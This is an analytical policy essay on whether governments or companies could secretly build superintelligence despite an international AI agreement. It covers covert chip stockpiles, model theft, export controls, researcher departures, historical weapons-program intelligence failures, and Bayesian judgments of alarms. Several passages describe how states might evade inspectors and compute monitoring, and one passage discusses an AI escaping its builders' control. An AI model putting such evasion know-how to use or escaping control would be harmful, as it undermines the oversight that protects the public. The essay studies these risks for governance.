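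Some leaks would help less than this, because some methods work only in very large runs and others depend on huge collections of training exercises that are hard to copy. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, but this help shrinks as the gap narrows and stops when the follower catches up. Leaks of methods already in use can bring a covert program to the open frontier, but they may not take it much further.

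Plan A creates an exception, because companies publish new methods before governments decide whether to ban them. In the story, the two governments ban the technique behind the dispute over AI that keeps learning after its release, but only after it is widely known. The AI Futures Project says the technique would be "a huge gift" to any covert programs. A covert program could help itself overtake the open effort by using the published technique, which the open effort cannot use.

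Stealing a finished model would save even more time. The plan's open effort reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035 and stays there until 2040. In the covert branch, the secret program gets slightly past that level in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence only about a year later. If it stole an expert-level model in 2035, it might reach superintelligence soon afterward.

Plan A tries to prevent model theft by giving data centers outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards would also search people for USB drives. These precautions seem at least as important as finding the last few hidden chips. They would be hardest to enforce against the government hosting the data center, so the other side's auditors would need to watch the exits too.

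### Starting after AI can do the research

A covert program would have much less left to do if the deal began late. In Gan's scenario, a developer racing at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up along the way, so the second half of it takes only about three months.

At one-fourteenth of the speed, a covert program would take 21 years to cover the whole distance and three and a half years to cover the second half. Delaying a deal by 15 months could therefore give the open project over 17 fewer years of safety from a covert program of the same relative size. Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so this estimate is not an independent check on Plan A's timing.

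The shortage of chips might also hurt the program more at this stage. While people do most of the research, a government can partly make up for missing chips by hiring more researchers. Once AI does the research, the same chips have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. If a is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the last three months of work would take the program about ten years. The full distance would take much longer, 61 years, under the same assumption, so an early deal is safer either way.

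### Chips that fail and cannot be replaced

If inspectors track every new chip, a covert program has to keep using the chips it already has. One reader of Plan A suggested that most of these would break after about five years of use, but good estimates are hard to find. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors on a supercomputer that uses Nvidia chips, including H100s. It projects that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle failures.

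Needing this extra capacity would slow the program only slightly. If it had to keep a sixth of its chips as spares, it would take between 15 and 16 years instead of 14 under the square-root rule. But the study mainly covers interruptions, which technicians can often fix, and permanent losses matter more over a decade.

The formula for leaks also covers chip wear if k is negative. If 5 percent of the chips fail permanently each year, the program needs about 18 years, and at 10 percent it needs 26. Above about 13 percent, it never finishes, because its research slows down faster than it approaches the goal. If chips last five years on average, the program would lose about 18 percent of them a year, so wear alone could keep it from finishing.

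Better methods can offset chip failures. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year but leaked methods made the rest 1.2 times as useful, the program would finish in about 11 years. The open project therefore can't count on chip failures to stop a secret program unless it also keeps its methods from leaking.

### When everyone else stops

Under a complete halt, a secret program would get no new methods from the open effort and would have no newer models to steal, so it would advance more slowly. But each step would put it further ahead of everyone else.

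After five years, the program with 500,000 chips would have made as much progress as the old race made in about four months. In a full halt, its models would then be about four months ahead of anyone else's. In Plan A, the open effort would have reached the level of the best human experts in the same five years, so the covert program would probably be far behind it. Other countries could also defend themselves with many expert-level AI systems.

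A covert program therefore gains a military or political advantage much sooner under a halt. The danger that it loses control of its own AI depends instead on how capable the AI is and how careful the program is. A halt reduces this danger by slowing the program, but then nobody else has a more capable, well-tested system to help if something goes wrong.

One of Plan A's authors imagined a halt in which governments dismantle the chip industry. By 2040, a covert program with 100,000 chips might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The square-root rule suggests much slower progress. In ten years, the program would make as much progress as 100 million research chips would make in less than four months. Even if open research had been making methods ten times as efficient each year, the program would make them only about twice as efficient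 over the decade. The author's example is plausible only if small experiments are much more useful than the rule implies.

A reader gave other reasons to worry less about a covert program in such a world. If both governments feared AI enough to destroy their own chip factories, they might not want a covert program. Even if one of them started one, its AI would have few large data centers or robots to take over, whereas Plan A would provide plenty of both. Plan A's scenario has at least 20 billion H100-equivalents by 2033. If a covert program seized even 1 percent of those, it would have 400 times as many chips as it had hidden.

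Another participant in the discussion replied that fear would not remove the temptation to cheat. Two frightened governments might set a stricter limit on AI, but each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it slightly. That seems right if the advantage is large and the risk of disaster is small. A government that expected its own program to end in disaster would have much less reason to start one.

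A country that breaks the agreement could also catch up faster if chip production continues during the pause. In Gan's model, a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If both sides first pause for two years while their compute keeps growing, the rival needs 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability is the same. These figures assume a whole national effort, so they don't apply to a secret program with a fixed stock of hidden chips. But such a program could prepare methods in secret until its government was ready to break the agreement and use them in its declared data centers. This would be much less effective if the halt also stopped chip production.

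### Whether its output would give it away

A covert program that escaped inspectors might still attract attention when it used what it had built. If a superintelligence tried to build robots, chip factories or a large drone force, other governments would probably notice. Plan A would make such projects easier to spot by confining AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones, which Astral Codex Ten describes as "heavily monitored by all parties", so a sudden boom elsewhere would be hard to explain.

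Other uses would leave much less evidence. A government could use its model to plan diplomacy, find weaknesses in foreign computer systems, or improve the next model. If it broke into a foreign network, the victim might not know whether the attacker had a secret AI, a legal one, or very good hackers. An unusually capable system would stand out more during a full halt than in Plan A, where many countries would have expert-level AI and surprising inventions would be common.

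A covert program's output is a weak warning sign for most of the program's life, because the most valuable thing it can produce is usually a better model, which it doesn't have to show to outsiders. By the time the program began building factories, it might already have superintelligence.

The slow pace gives investigators more time to find the program. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each year, they would have a 77 percent chance over 14 years but only 47 percent over six. Keeping methods and models from the program slows it down, which also makes it more likely that someone finds it in time.

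## Judging pressure from a secret program that may not exist

Investigators who find no secret AI program still can't be sure that none exists. A government that suspects one may speed up its own work, whether or not its suspicion is correct. If its rival notices and responds, two governments that were both keeping their promises can end up in a race.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes how this pressure could begin. Once AGI looks like an engineering problem that a huge budget could solve in a few years, a government may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" and start immediately, even without evidence of what the rival is doing. Governments have also had to judge rivals' secret nuclear and biological weapons programs, and have made serious mistakes by both overestimating and underestimating them.

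### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led part of the American atomic program, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. They did, but at about the time the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one.

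The Manhattan Project's secrecy made the mistake harder to correct. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the project's leaders could not tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, so intelligence officers could not judge Germany's progress. In late 1943 the army created a special mission, Alsos, to follow the Allied armies and find out.

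By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress toward a bomb. It could track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In November, Alsos's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, agreed with the British after studying captured documents, laboratories and samples of river water. Groves seems to have doubted this conclusion until the spring of 1945, when Alsos captured the leading German scientists and about 1,100 tons of uranium ore.

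A program that starts because of one rival can easily continue for other reasons once that rival is no longer a threat. The fear of a German bomb lasted over a year longer than the evidence for it, and the Manhattan Project didn't slow down when the fear faded. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos for that reason. The United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no bomb to deter. By 1945, Alsos was also trying to keep German scientists and materials away from a new rival, the Soviet Union.

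### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, and in April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. By then it had decided to build a much larger program of its own. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make diseases deadlier and harder to treat. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In *Biohazard*, its former deputy chief, Alibek, counts more than forty sites.

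Soviet officials had trouble believing that the Americans had really given up biological weapons. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet program that American work was continuing in secret. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials knew better, but Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win money for weapons. The United States added to the suspicion by spreading false hints in the late 1960s that it had a secret biological program. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes their book.

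Suspicion was probably only one of the causes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology and reportedly said that the Communist Party would pay for one weapon but not for ten medicines. The official records remain secret, so nobody can say how much each motive mattered.

The first strong clue came in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that the Soviet government continued to deny everything, even after British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The expanded program had run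 for about seven years before the first strong clue, 17 before a senior insider described it and 20 before the government admitted it.

Nobody used the weapons in a war, so the West avoided the worst consequences of failing to detect them. But Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's main nuclear research center twice a year. They saw only what Iraq had declared, which was not much more than a quarter of the site. In November 1990, American agencies estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no coordinated program. Iraq had been running one since 1981. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that it employed 7,000 scientists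 and 20,000 workers, and that Iraq was only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Iraq's defeat gave inspectors the right to visit any suspected site. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes a plant that Iraq said made transformers but that had a far larger electricity supply than that required. Reconnaissance photographs showed that as soon as the first inspection team left, Iraqis dug up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. When guards stopped the second team at the gate of a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

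Iraq admitted to the enrichment work on July 7, 1991, less than two months after the first inspection began. It acknowledged research on the weapon itself only in October, after inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad. Routine inspections had missed all of this for about ten years.

The surprise strongly influenced later judgments. In October 2002 most American agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a weapon within the decade. They relied heavily on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes, which could have been parts for uranium centrifuges but had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in Iraq's conventional rockets. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the president, concludes that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and that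 some took contrary evidence as a sign of better concealment.

Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found neither a nuclear program nor the biological and chemical stockpiles that the agencies had predicted. Knight Ridder's *INTELLIGENCE Report* noted that the commission ranked this among the most damaging intelligence failures in recent American history. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission also found that American intelligence on North Korea and Iran was not much better.

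Missing one program had made the agencies too ready to believe there was another. Like Groves, they wanted proof that no program existed, which is almost impossible to get from a hostile country.

### How much to believe after silence or an alarm

A government can use Bayes' rule to avoid both mistakes. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a secret AI program. Its monitoring has a 70 percent chance of raising an alarm if the program exists and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't.

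Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real program. Monitoring would raise an alarm in 70 of them and miss the other 30. In the 900 without a program, it would raise 45 false alarms and stay silent 855 times. The chance that a program exists is then:

After silence: 30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3 percent

After an alarm: 70 / (70 + 45) ≈ 61 percent

Silence is therefore fairly reassuring, and an alarm is serious but far from conclusive, since about four alarms in ten are false. These figures are only illustrative, because the results depend heavily on the chance of detection and on the starting belief that a secret program exists. The real chance of detection varies with the size of the hidden sites, among other things, and nobody knows the right starting belief.

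| Assumptions | Belief after silence | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3% | 61% |
| Starting belief of 50% | 24% | 93% |
| Only a 20% chance of detection | 9% | 31% |

A very suspicious government would still put the chance of cheating at about one in four after finding nothing. If monitoring is poor, finding nothing hardly changes anyone's estimate.

A second, independent check after an alarm is very useful. If it has the same error rates and finds nothing, belief that the secret program exists falls from 61 to 33 percent, and if it also raises an alarm, belief rises to 96 percent. If both alarms rely on the same source, a government that treats them as independent would make that jump to 96 percent without learning anything new. Almost everything American agencies thought they knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball,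 who had made it up. The WMD Commission warns that a stream of reports from the same source can look like confirmation.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows the longer an agreement lasts. If the 5 percent rate applies to each year separately, an honest government has a 40 percent chance of setting off at least one in ten years. An agreement that could not survive a false alarm would probably not last for decades.

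### When suspicion threatens the agreement

MIRI's proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety required. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and acknowledge that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the treaty and the risk of causing a disaster by abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

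Let p be the chance that a covert program exists, q the chance that such a program would cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it, and r the chance of a catastrophe if the government abandons the treaty and races. A leader who cares only about avoiding catastrophe should keep the treaty as long as p × q is less than r.

If q is 30 percent and r is 10 percent, the leader should keep the treaty unless p is above 33 percent. An alarm that raised p to 61 percent would be enough to justify abandoning the treaty, while if no alarm came, the covert risk would be only about 1 percent. If racing carried a 25 percent risk, p would have to be above 83 percent, so a single alarm would not be enough. The formula also makes racing look better than it is, because abandoning the treaty would not make the covert program disappear. But a leader who thought a rival's safe success was as bad as a catastrophe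 would use a higher q and abandon the treaty sooner.

The treaty would also let leaders respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and disrupt the program if those failed. These seem much better responses than a race when leaders are 61 percent sure that a secret program exists. Racing would be a mistake in about four cases out of ten, and it would give an honest rival a good reason to start the program it had been accused of having.

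Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to assume the other is hiding chips, whether or not it is. This is one reason they want inspectors to search for existing chips instead of relying on governments to declare them. In 2025 they thought large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but might appear as governments realized how much superintelligence would matter.

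### Officials who want a particular answer

Even with better monitoring, someone has to decide whether an odd power reading is a clerical error or a hidden data center, and that person may prefer one answer. Compton's warning about Germany, for example, supported the faster American program he wanted. Soviet leaders could not trust their own officials either. According to Hoffman, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry sent Gorbachev a very selective account of the biological program in May 1990.

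Officials can also have reasons to play evidence down. Hoffman dates Pasechnik's defection to weeks before President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, but Bush did not mention the biological weapons at that meeting. The two men had other urgent business, including the future of Germany, and the formal protest came more than five months later. A leader whose career depended on an AI agreement might be just as reluctant to accuse a partner of breaking it.

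Biased reporting changes how likely a secret program is after an alarm or after silence. If officials exaggerated so much that leaders heard a false alarm 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, the chance of a program after an alarm would be only 28 percent. If officials instead suppressed half the genuine alarms, the chance of a program after silence would be 7 percent instead of 3 percent. Leaders who did not know about the bias would still use the original figures.

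Removing political pressure would not be enough to prevent mistakes. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone had pressed analysts to change their judgments about Iraq, yet those judgments were badly wrong. Time's *No Holds Barred* points out that the Commission did not decide whether senior officials had exaggerated the results.

In a two-power project, both governments could read the same instruments in licensed data centers, so neither would have to take the other's word for what happened there. This would solve part of the problem, but evidence of a program outside those data centers would come mostly from spies and defectors, and governments rarely share such sources with a rival.

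### Why AI may be different

These cases are a poor guide to how often secret programs get caught, because they leave out any program that was never found. Iraq's program was discovered because the country lost a war, and neither the United States nor China will accept the kind of inspections imposed on a defeated country.

How long a program stays secret may also matter more with AI. The Soviet program ran for 17 years before Pasechnik defected. By the earlier estimates, a covert AI program could reach superintelligence in about 14 years, or in six if it had more chips, so one hidden for as long as the Soviet program could succeed before it was discovered. Large AI sites should be easier to find than biological laboratories because, like Iraq's enrichment plant, they need a great deal of electricity. But a government could secretly support private companies instead of building its own laboratory,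 as Levin and Maas note.

The West knew little about the Soviet biological threat, but it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It might have no such protection against a secret superintelligence, so failing to detect a program would be far more dangerous. However, a German bomb would have threatened only Germany's enemies, whereas an AI that escaped control would also threaten the government that built it. A government that believed this would be less tempted to cheat, so its rivals could reasonably start out less suspicious. To decide how suspicious to be at first, intelligence agencies would need to learn what the other side's leaders think about the dangers of AI, as well as how many chips they have.

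## Judging whether companies and researchers could move out of reach

A developer that dislikes a joint project's rules could move to a country outside the project rather than hide. A company can register in another country, ship its chips to new data centers, or rent compute abroad, and its researchers can leave without it.

| Move | What the mover gains | What it leaves behind | Laws that still reach it |
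|---|---|---|---|
| Company changes its legal home | A different regulator, new investors and suppliers | Data centers and some staff | Chip export controls, and the old country's laws on technology and investment |
| Data centers move | Distance from inspectors | Buildings and power connections | American limits on re-exporting chips |
| Company rents compute | Chips without building anything | Control of the hardware | Laws of the host, the provider and the chip supplier |
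| Researchers leave | A new employer, perhaps with more money or freedom | Code, data, colleagues and compute | Trade-secret law, and rules that follow citizens abroad |

### Changing a company's legal home

Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, tried to stop being a Chinese company. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), re-incorporating in Singapore let its parent company avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for over $2 billion.

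The move got around American law but not Chinese law. In April 2026 Beijing blocked the sale on national security grounds, and in June Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August, Manus was returning to independence and deleting some of the user data it had collected under Meta, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

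Beijing had no authority over Singapore, but it probably didn't need any, because Tencent was one of Manus's early investors and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Manus was also easier to relocate than a frontier developer would be, since it built its agent on other companies' models and owned no large data centers. A government that could undo this move could probably undo a bigger one, which it would be much more determined to stop.

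Many shipping companies have escaped their home governments' rules by registering their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which offer lower taxes and looser labor rules. These three "flags of convenience" now cover almost half the world's tonnage. Other governments responded by regulating ships in port. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, whatever flag they flew.

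An AI company that moved abroad would similarly depend on chip suppliers and customers in countries in the project. But a ship has to enter a port every few weeks, while a developer that already has enough chips can finish a training run before a cutoff hurts it.

The model itself is easy to move. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended American export controls to the weights of some advanced closed models, but it never enforced the framework. In November 2026 the bureau formally withdrew most of the framework, including the control on weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).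 Commerce can still restrict particular models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but a joint project would need a permanent rule that applied before a company started copying.

### Moving chips or renting them

Chips take longer to move than model weights, mainly because they need a data center to house them. The servers for 20,000 H100s weigh over 300 tons, which a few cargo planes could carry, but a major data center takes about 22 months to approve and build even in the Emirates. American export controls also still apply to chips that are already abroad, so an owner may need a license to send them from one foreign country to another.

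Companies can avoid the wait by renting compute abroad. ChinaTechNews reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centers across Southeast Asia, and cites an IFP estimate that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI compute. Losing that quarter would slow Chinese research by about 13 percent, under the square-root rule derived from Parrack's figures. The slowdown could be greater for companies that do most of their training abroad. It could also be smaller, because Chinese buyers may need to rent less now that Washington has approved sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to them.

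The United States restricted this kind of renting on November 19, 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

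The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and then rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license too. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

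According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

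That is low enough to prevent a frontier run. At the realistic speed used earlier, 758 H100s would need about a century to perform 10^27 operations, the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. They could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about seven months. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting chips among connected sites, because the rule treats sites that work together as a single data center.

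The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip limits on countries that tolerate evasion.

ChinaTechNews objects that the rule covers hardware but not renting it out. That is a little harsh, since a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer now needs a license. But the objection is fair for data centers that already have their chips, because the main penalty is losing access to new ones, and a provider might decide that a large contract is worth that penalty. The rule also depends on what exporters know about their customers' customers. Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing Nvidia chips, is suspected of selling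 Chinese companies remote access of this kind, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let Commerce license remote access itself, but the Senate has not passed it.

The rule has a bigger gap for a joint project, because it depends on a customer's nationality. It would not stop an American or French developer from renting chips in the Gulf to escape the project's limits. A Chinese company that genuinely moved its headquarters and ownership to Singapore might also fall outside the rule, although data centers must check for Chinese owners. An allied project could use the rule against Chinese developers largely as is, but a two-power project would need to replace it with one based on what the customer was training.

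### How much a few researchers can take with them

MIRI worries more about researchers moving out of a treaty's reach than about companies doing so. Its Technical Governance Team, which drafted its proposed treaty, argues that few researchers can advance frontier AI, so programs outside the treaty would gain "disproportionate capability" if even a few of them moved there. Member states would also lose some of their own talent. Fear of this could discourage governments from joining.

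The history of AI companies partly supports this. Seven people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and about three years later Anthropic had a model as good as any other. Elon Musk and eleven researchers started xAI in 2023, and it reached the frontier in about two years. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in France that year, but it has never caught up with the leading American companies.

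Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all had excellent founders, but Anthropic could rent huge numbers of chips from Google and Amazon, and xAI built its Colossus supercomputer, while Mistral had much less compute. Three companies are too few to prove anything, and the two American ones also had more investors and more experienced people to hire. Still, it looks as if a small group can start a frontier developer only where it can quickly get chips and several hundred colleagues.

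The earlier estimates of how far behind each state is give a rough limit on how much time a state could gain from know-how alone. A state with 20,000 H100-equivalents was about 10 months further behind with outdated methods than with the best current ones, so researchers who brought every current method with them could save it at most about 10 months. A state with 200,000 chips would save only about four months, but would end up just six months behind.

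A few researchers could bring only part of this. Developing a frontier model takes hundreds of people, and DeepSeek listed about 200 contributors to its V3 model. One of them may know how to keep a large training run stable and another how to filter the data, but neither can reproduce the company's code from memory. Still, a researcher can save new colleagues a lot of time by telling them which ideas failed.

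The closest nuclear parallel to a researcher leaving the project is A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. Khan went home to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. This probably saved Pakistan years, but the country still needed about a decade to be able to build a bomb. Khan's documents mattered at least as much as his memory, so a project worried about departing researchers should also worry about the files they could take with them.

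Researchers already move between American and Chinese developers. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. They joined companies that already had large teams and many chips, so they could contribute immediately. But China does not depend on people like them. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

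A pause would make researchers' departures more dangerous. While the project keeps improving its methods, a departed researcher's knowledge of them goes out of date, perhaps within a year or two. During a pause, that knowledge stays current, and the researchers whose work has stopped have the most reason to leave.

### Stopping people from leaving

China has gone furthest in restricting travel. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) mentions earlier reports that China had kept senior AI engineers from going abroad, for fear that Western companies would recruit them. By late September 2026, startup founders, managers and leading researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed Beijing's permission even for short private trips, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor.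 Beijing had just extended the restrictions to their spouses and children.

Broader rules took effect on September 15. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China can bar citizens from leaving if they break its technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Those who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Officials said ordinary travelers had nothing to fear, but many people in China were alarmed.

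MIRI's proposal is less strict about travel but stricter about work. Member states would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from visiting "rogue states", and would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Researchers who broke this rule could be arrested even if they had moved abroad, though such a rule works best on people who want to return home eventually. The United States imposed a similar rule in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some quickly left their jobs.

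Supporters of exit limits can point out that nobody can take back what a researcher has told a new employer. If a single departure could bring a reckless developer months closer to superintelligence, banning some kinds of travel for a few hundred people might seem a small sacrifice. Governments already limit the freedom of people with access to military secrets.

Stopping researchers from leaving would seriously restrict their liberty, however. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. It allows exceptions for national security, but only when they are necessary. The Soviet Union cited access to secrets to refuse exit visas for years, sometimes to people whose knowledge was long out of date. Restricting spouses and children is even harder to defend,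 since they know nothing about training models and are kept mainly as hostages to make the researcher return.

Exit limits can also fail to keep expertise in a country. A researcher can send a description of a method abroad without travelling. Talented students may avoid a field if entering it means giving up their passports, and Chinese researchers in California have a new reason not to return to China.

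The case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, is a warning against treating researchers badly. In 1950 the US government took away his security clearance because it suspected him of being a Communist. He tried to go to China, but the government kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. It then let him leave, and he led China's missile program. The delay may have had some value, but Qian might never have wanted to go if the government had treated him better.

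### Paying people to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would go to work for Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of these scientists to do civilian research. Few are known to have left for hostile states, though nobody can say how many would have gone without the money.

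Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about 20 percent would consider working in countries such as Iran or North Korea. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing. This is encouraging, but the scientists who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with, and saying yes in a survey is much easier than moving abroad. Payments are also hard to target. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office found that, in a related American program, over half of some 6,450 scientists in its sample did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction.

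The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants a similar program that would fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers. Paying 20,000 people $500,000 a year would cost $10 billion, which a joint project could easily afford. That is about 1.5 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

Money may not be enough, though. Soviet scientists needed to feed their families, while many leading AI researchers are already rich and care more about working on the best models. These researchers would need interesting problems and plenty of compute, which a project could provide through safety research. It could also pay people who resign to take a year off before joining another developer, as some companies already do. A paid year off restricts their choice of work but leaves them free to travel, and it would be much fairer than an exit ban. During a long pause, however,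 it would only postpone the problem, because the methods they knew would still be current when the year ended.

### Which moves could create a new frontier developer

A new frontier developer is most likely to appear if experienced researchers move to a country that already has the chips. The Emirates are the obvious candidate. They are probably 12 to 24 months behind, partly because their teams are weaker, and a hundred good researchers could remove much of that weakness within a year or two. Russia could hire the same people and still be well over a year behind, because it has too few chips.

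A whole company that moved with its model and methods would start at the frontier. This would be the worst case for the project, but also the easiest to see coming. The company would soon fall behind if it couldn't take its compute or replace it, and registering in another country would not give it chips or new ideas. Rented compute can support a new frontier developer, as it did for Anthropic, but only if the provider and the government that controls the chips allow it for long enough.

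Most other moves would speed up a developer that already exists. For an allied project, the most worrying would be researchers moving to Chinese companies and Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because a rival only a few months behind needs little help to catch up. In the two-power case, both would happen inside the project, and researchers who wanted to escape its rules would have to go elsewhere. The project could do more about this by controlling where large numbers of chips go than by controlling where people go, and it would not have to restrict anyone's travel.

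## Working out how large a lead makes caution affordable

A joint project can go slowly for as long as it stays ahead of the strongest outsider. How long that is depends on the size of its lead and on the difference between the two speeds:

Months the lead lasts = L / (outsider's speed − project's speed)

L is the lead in months of progress. A speed of 1 means one month of ordinary full-speed progress per calendar month, and a project that has stopped has a speed of 0. If the project is at least as fast as the outsider, the lead never runs out.

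### Stopping, slowing down and ordinary precautions

IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China. If China's speed is set at 1 and the United States stopped, the lead would last 8 / (1 − 0), or 8 months. If the United States continued at half China's speed, the lead would last 8 / (1 − 0.5), or 16 months.

On METR's measure, half speed means that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. Suppose the project's models can do tasks that take a person 27 hours, and the outsider's, eight months behind, can do tasks that take just under six. After 16 months with only the project at half speed, both can do tasks of about 126 hours.

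In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a developer that halves the growth rate of its compute also halves its speed. A project could slow down sooner by taking chips away from research, but by the square-root rule it would have to cut its research compute by three quarters to halve its speed.

Slowing to half speed makes the lead last twice as long as a full stop does, but both delay dangerous AI by the same amount. In 16 months at half speed, the project makes eight months of progress, which leaves it eight months behind where it could have been. An eight-month stop sets it back equally far. At half speed, safety researchers get newer models to study along the way, while a full stop gives them longer with the model they have.

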